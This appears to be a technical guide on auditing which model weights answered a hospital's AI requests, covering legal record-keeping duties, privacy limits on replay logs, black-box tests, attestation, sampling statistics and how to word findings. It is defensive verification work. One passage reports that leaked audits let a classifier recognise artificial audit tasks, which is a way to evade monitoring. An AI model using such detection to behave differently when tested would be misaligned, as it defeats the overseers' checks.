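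The audits check whether a developer follows the law's requirements on managing catastrophic risks. One requirement is that the developer publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. An auditor might reasonably ask for digests of the stored checkpoints, but the law doesn't mention them. It also doesn't require developers to show customers which weights answered a request.

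The law does require some useful records. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and customers could compare the date with changes in their own logs. The developer must also keep each full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years, but that duty doesn't cover logs of individual requests. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury.

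### Where a duty to identify the weights might come from

| Rule | Record of events | Record of model version | Proof of which weights ran | Provision that could imply more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Required for high-risk systems | Arguable | Not required | Identifying substantial modifications; following the instructions for use |
| HIPAA technical safeguards | Required | Not mentioned | Not required | Limiting access to approved programs; verifying entities |
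| Illinois law | Required for serious incidents | Public report on each new or substantially modified model | Not required | Protecting unreleased weights from modification |

Rules outside this table may require proof. The EU AI Act's annex on technical documentation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and security standards for AI could each contain stricter terms. The hospital's contract with the overflow company can also require a digest or an attestation report, even if no law does.

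### Privacy and the text needed for a replay

A replay check needs the complete prompt and answer, which in this case contain a patient's medical details. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. AESIA also advises organisations to define the scope of a log so that they don't collect irrelevant information.

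datenschutz notizen, a German site on data protection, calls the AI Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. It doesn't follow that a hospital must keep every prompt for six months. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, which may not need the full text, and the six-month rule gives way where data protection law provides otherwise. A log without text might therefore satisfy the law but make a replay impossible.

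The hospital has four common ways to reduce the amount of patient information it stores or exposes:

| Approach | What the hospital keeps | What it costs the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | A digest of each prompt and answer | No replay unless somebody else has the exact text |
| Sampling | Full text for a random share of requests | Most individual notes can't be checked |
| Short retention | Full text for a few weeks, then only the other fields | No replay for late complaints |
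| Restricted access | Full text that only a few people can open | Slower work, and more dependence on the hospital |

**Hashes.** If the notes application still has the original draft, the auditor can hash it and check that the result matches the gateway's record. If the application kept only the doctor's corrected version, the hashes won't match and the auditor can't recover the draft. Short answers such as "non-smoker" would be easy to guess from their hashes unless the hospital added a secret random number to each before hashing, as in a commitment, and stored that number safely. The hashes may still count as personal data if the hospital can link them to patients.

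With sampling, the hospital might keep the text of 100 of the day's 2,000 overflow requests. If each request had an independent 10% chance of being diverted by the company, the chance that the sample would contain none of the diverted requests is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. If the company diverted only 0.8% of requests, that chance would be about 45%. The sample is much less useful in a dispute over one note, because the hospital probably (95%) didn't keep the text. As with any replay check, the hospital should choose the sample only after the answers arrive.

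**Short retention** works best if the hospital first runs replay checks on all the overflow answers, which would cost a few dollars a day. It could then delete the text after 30 days and keep the scores. A later auditor would have to trust those scores unless the hospital also kept a small sample of texts to recheck. For a high-risk system in the EU, the hospital's lawyers would have to decide, before deleting the text, whether it is part of the logs that Article 26 requires the hospital to keep for six months.

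Deleting text can also conflict with protecting the log against alteration. TechTarget's article advises that audit logs for compliance must be immutable. If the gateway computes a record's digest from the full text, nobody can recompute it after the text is deleted. The gateway can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its digest in the record. The hospital can then delete the text without invalidating the record's inclusion proof.

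**Restricted access** loses the least evidence. In Aptible's gateway, any member of the customer's organisation can browse a key's request logs, but only certain owners can open the prompts and responses. An outside auditor might have to work at the hospital and leave without copies. Illinois similarly lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying. The auditor could still choose which notes to replay and watch the check run on the hospital's machine, but would have to verify the checker's software and its copy of M, because the hospital could alter either to hide an error.

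## Planning the checks and reporting the result

The auditor wants to know whether M answered all 10,000 requests from one day. Before choosing checks, the auditor should restate this as a claim that evidence could contradict and decide whom to trust.

### Stating the claim

The register already contains the claim for the hospital's own servers, which is that they run the checkpoint with digest 8c1f… at 16 bits with no adapters. The claim about the overflow has to allow for the provider's choices. The safety committee might accept M at 16 or 8 bits, with or without the provider's standard system prompt, which makes four permitted configurations.

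An auditor who doesn't list the permitted configurations will probably accuse honest providers. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell coding agents and ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine ordinary configurations. Its test flagged 68.6% of honest audits when it compared the answers only with the default configuration, but 1.4% when it compared them with all nine and flagged a service only if none fitted. Across several open-weight models, using four times as many tasks raised the default-only test's average false-alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample also makes a permitted difference easier to detect.

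Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because some permitted changes, such as switching off the model's reasoning, affected the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a 4-bit copy did. A threshold high enough to pass every permitted configuration never detected the 4-bit copy.

Lu and colleagues also require a single configuration to fit all the evidence. Suppose one test of the overflow fits M only with the system prompt, and another fits M only without it. Each result looks acceptable alone, but no permitted configuration fits both, so the claim fails. Lu and colleagues tested the method only on programming tasks, so the hospital would have to recalibrate it.

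The auditor's choice of evidence also depends on whom the auditor distrusts.

| Who might be wrong or dishonest | What they could falsify | Evidence that doesn't depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's administrators | Any record not yet covered by a witness's root | The applications' receipts and request counts |
| The engineers who run the hospital's servers | The load records | A replay check on a separate machine |
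| The provider | Returned names, token counts and its own load records | Black-box tests, attestation, or a replay check with the hospital's seeds |
| The chip maker | Attestation reports | Replay checks and cryptographic proofs |

### Choosing checks by access

The auditor can trace all 8,000 requests on the hospital's own servers to a load record, compare the request counts, and replay a random sample on a separate machine. The replay check matters most if the auditor distrusts the engineers who keep the load records.

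**A provider serving open weights.** If the provider accepts seeds and returns token identifiers, the hospital can replay every overflow answer for a few dollars a day. Otherwise it needs a black-box test, and the number of test requests depends on the substitution it wants to catch. In one setting with long answers, *API-TAIL* tried to detect the previous release of the claimed model:

| Share of requests diverted | Power, 100 requests | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
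|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

A hospital worried that 5% of its requests are going to an old release would therefore learn little from a pass, even with 400 requests. To enforce a 16-bit requirement, it should ask for replay data or attestation instead.

**A provider serving closed weights.** If the provider is a reseller, the auditor can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. For the test by Miao and colleagues, collecting the reference answers takes 5,000 requests, which cost between 6 and 96 cents for the four models they priced. The auditor can reuse these answers in later audits. If the provider is the developer, there is no separate reference, so the auditor can check only whether the endpoint's behaviour has changed, unless the developer offers attestation or a proof.

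Researchers have tried other signals for identifying closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses summaries of the model's reasoning, and warns that tests based only on answers or style often fail against realistic substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, because a provider's system prompt can make an honest endpoint fail a text-based test. It reports distinguishing all 630 pairs of checkpoints it evaluated. But when Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method, it flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration. Lu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so the hospital should try any test on known honest and substituted endpoints before relying on it.

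For an unfamiliar reseller, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend four stages: a fingerprint test, a comparison of answer distributions, three sessions on a benchmark, and a check of who legally operates the service. They advise customers to avoid an endpoint that fails any stage. At the false-alarm rates they measured, about 7.5% of honest endpoints would fail one of the first two stages if the errors were independent. That rate is acceptable for choosing a supplier, since the hospital can pick another, but too high for accusing a supplier of fraud.

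Tests can be much harder to detect when they are disguised as ordinary work. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits. It then recognised at least 99.6% of further audits built from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real issues in the software projects that the ordinary requests also came from.

### What each method can detect

The matrix covers the seven ways the hospital's log could mislead. "Yes" means the method can find the problem from one affected request, "Samples" means it needs many requests, and "No" means it misses the problem. The last three columns assume that the necessary seeds, signatures or commitments were in place before the request.

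| Case | Log comparison | Load-time digest | Black-box test | Replay check | Attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway rule chose another model | Yes | No | Samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hospital's server loaded other weights | Only if their size differs | Yes | Samples | Samples | Yes | Yes |
| An application called a model directly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
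| A reseller used a smaller model | No | No | Samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's router or safety system switched models | If the provider reports it | No | Samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider ran M at 4 bits or with an adapter | No | No | Samples, with some tests | Samples | Yes | Yes |
| The provider diverted a tenth of requests | No | No | Samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only log comparison, which here includes firewall records and invoices, can find direct calls, because the other methods need an answer to examine. The load-time digest covers only the hospital's own servers.

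A "Yes" for replay is inferred for smaller models, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them. The proof column is also optimistic, because most proofs would require the provider to serve a whole-number version of M.

For most days, the hospital could combine log comparison, load-time digests and replay checks. Attestation would be worth adding if the provider won't supply what the hospital needs to run a replay.

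### How many records to check

If the provider diverts a share $r$ of requests at random, a check that never errs will find at least one of them among $n$ random records with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. If the check catches only a share $d$ of the diverted records it examines, the probability is $1-(1-rd)^n$. The table gives the number of records needed for a 95% probability.

| Share diverted | Check that never errs | Check that catches half |
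|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The auditor should sample the overflow separately. If the provider diverted 200 of the 2,000 overflow requests, 29 random records from them would be enough. A sample from the whole day's log would need 149 records, because only 2% of all 10,000 requests were diverted.

A check with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of the 10,000 records even if M had answered every request. If another model answered 200 of the requests and the check catches 90% of those, it would flag 180 records correctly and about 98 wrongly, so roughly a third of the flags would be false. If another model answered only 20, about 85% of the flags would be false. The auditor therefore needs to investigate a flagged record and find more evidence before concluding that another model wrote the answer.

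The total number of flags is more informative. On a day with 2,000 honest overflow records, the same check would flag about 20 on average, and it would flag more than 30 on only about 1% of such days. If the provider diverted 1% of the overflow, the total would exceed 30 on about 95% of days. An auditor could therefore open an inquiry at 31 flags.

*IMMACULATE* uses a similar rule for its random audits, tolerating up to three flags among 3,000 requests. At the estimated false-alarm rate, this rule would reject an honest provider less than once in 10 million days. It would catch a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests on at least 30% of days, so that provider would be unlikely to go a month without being caught.

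These calculations assume that errors are independent. A software update at the provider could cause false alarms in hundreds of records at once, so many alarms don't rule out an honest explanation.

### After a mismatch

Suppose the check flags 60 of the 2,000 overflow notes. The auditor should first preserve the evidence. The hospital should suspend any scheduled deletion of prompts and answers, and copy the relevant gateway records, configuration versions and attestation reports. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping raw responses with the endpoint's address, the model name, the response time, the token counts and any token probabilities. If the flags concern one of the hospital's own servers, nobody should restart it until an engineer has saved its start-up options, software version and loaded adapters, and taken digests of its files. Ideally, the engineer would also copy the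 weights in memory, because the files may have changed since the server loaded them.

The auditor also has to decide when to tell the provider about the audit. An early request to preserve records could stop the provider from deleting them, but it could also prompt the provider to change the endpoint. To avoid prompting such a change, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't contact the services they audited. A black-box test takes minutes, so the hospital can run one first and send the request the same day.

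Next, the auditor can look for innocent explanations. One check is to sort the flags by time and compare them with known software updates. Another is to run M locally with an older chat template, or at 8 bits, to see whether this reproduces the mismatch. To test whether the provider ignores the temperature setting, the auditor can use a short probe from *API-TAIL*. The probe sends 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and compares the first 16 tokens of the answers.

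Miao and colleagues found that even a trivial instruction, to answer in lower case, made DeepSeek's Flash model fail at least 99% of audits. If the cause of a failure turns out to be precision or a system prompt, the auditor still has to check it against the committee's list, because the provider may have made an honest change that the hospital never approved.

The auditor should then repeat the test with fresh prompts and a threshold set in advance. Rerunning the same check on the same notes would probably reproduce the same false alarms. But new prompts test the endpoint as it is now, so a pass might only mean the provider has since fixed the fault.

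If the mismatch persists, the auditor should trace the route by asking the provider about the flagged response IDs. Meanwhile, stored answers from other models can suggest which model to look for. In simulations of complete substitution, Miao and colleagues identified the substitute 99.9% of the time from 50 answers, provided it was one of their candidates. When the provider diverted half its traffic, their estimate of the diverted share was typically off by 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by less than 2 with 2,500. Their method can also estimate how often a provider uses a disclosed fallback model, which would let the hospital check that use against the provider's stated policy.

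The safety committee should hear about the mismatch early, because the committee can suspend the overflow during the inquiry. If the auditor confirms that an unapproved model wrote some of the notes, the hospital should tell the doctors who used them so they can recheck the patients' records. The hospital's lawyers should decide whether patients or regulators also need to know.

### Wording the finding

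The report should state the level of identity, the requests it covers and the assumptions behind it. For the hospital's own servers, a complete trace could support a finding that the auditor has proved identity to a stated level:

> The checkpoint with digest 8c1f…, running at 16 bits with no adapters, answered the 8,000 requests that the gateway sent to the hospital's servers on 12 October. This finding assumes that nobody falsified the servers' load records. It does not cover the sampling settings.

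A black-box test supports only a finding that the endpoint was consistent with the claimed model:

> The provider's answers to 400 test requests between 14 and 16 October were consistent with M in a permitted configuration. In calibration, the test detected 93% of cases in which M's previous release answered a tenth of requests, but it rarely detected 4-bit copies of M. The result does not show which model produced any individual logged answer.

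The percentage should come from the hospital's own calibration with M. The test dates also matter, because these tests took place after the day under audit.

For the 10:42 note, the right finding is that the evidence has not established the model's identity:

> The evidence does not establish which model wrote the note of 10:42 on 12 October. The provider returned the name lab/m, but the hospital has no seed, signature or proof for this request. This finding is not evidence that another model wrote the note.

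The report of a failed test should also be worded carefully. It can say that the endpoint's answers differed from M's in every permitted configuration, but saying that the provider replaced M would add a cause to the evidence. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they state that even a match doesn't establish the operator's intent.

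Writing "The logs show that M answered" overstates the evidence, because the log contains model names but no measurement of the weights. For the 10:42 request, it would be accurate to write, "The gateway sent the request to api.provider.example under the name lab/m, and the provider returned an answer with the same name."

If the auditor has only the evidence in these examples, the answer to whether M handled all 10,000 requests is "not established". If the load records are genuine, M answered the 8,000 requests that went to the hospital's own servers. For the other 2,000, the auditor knows only that the provider's endpoint behaved like M a few days later.
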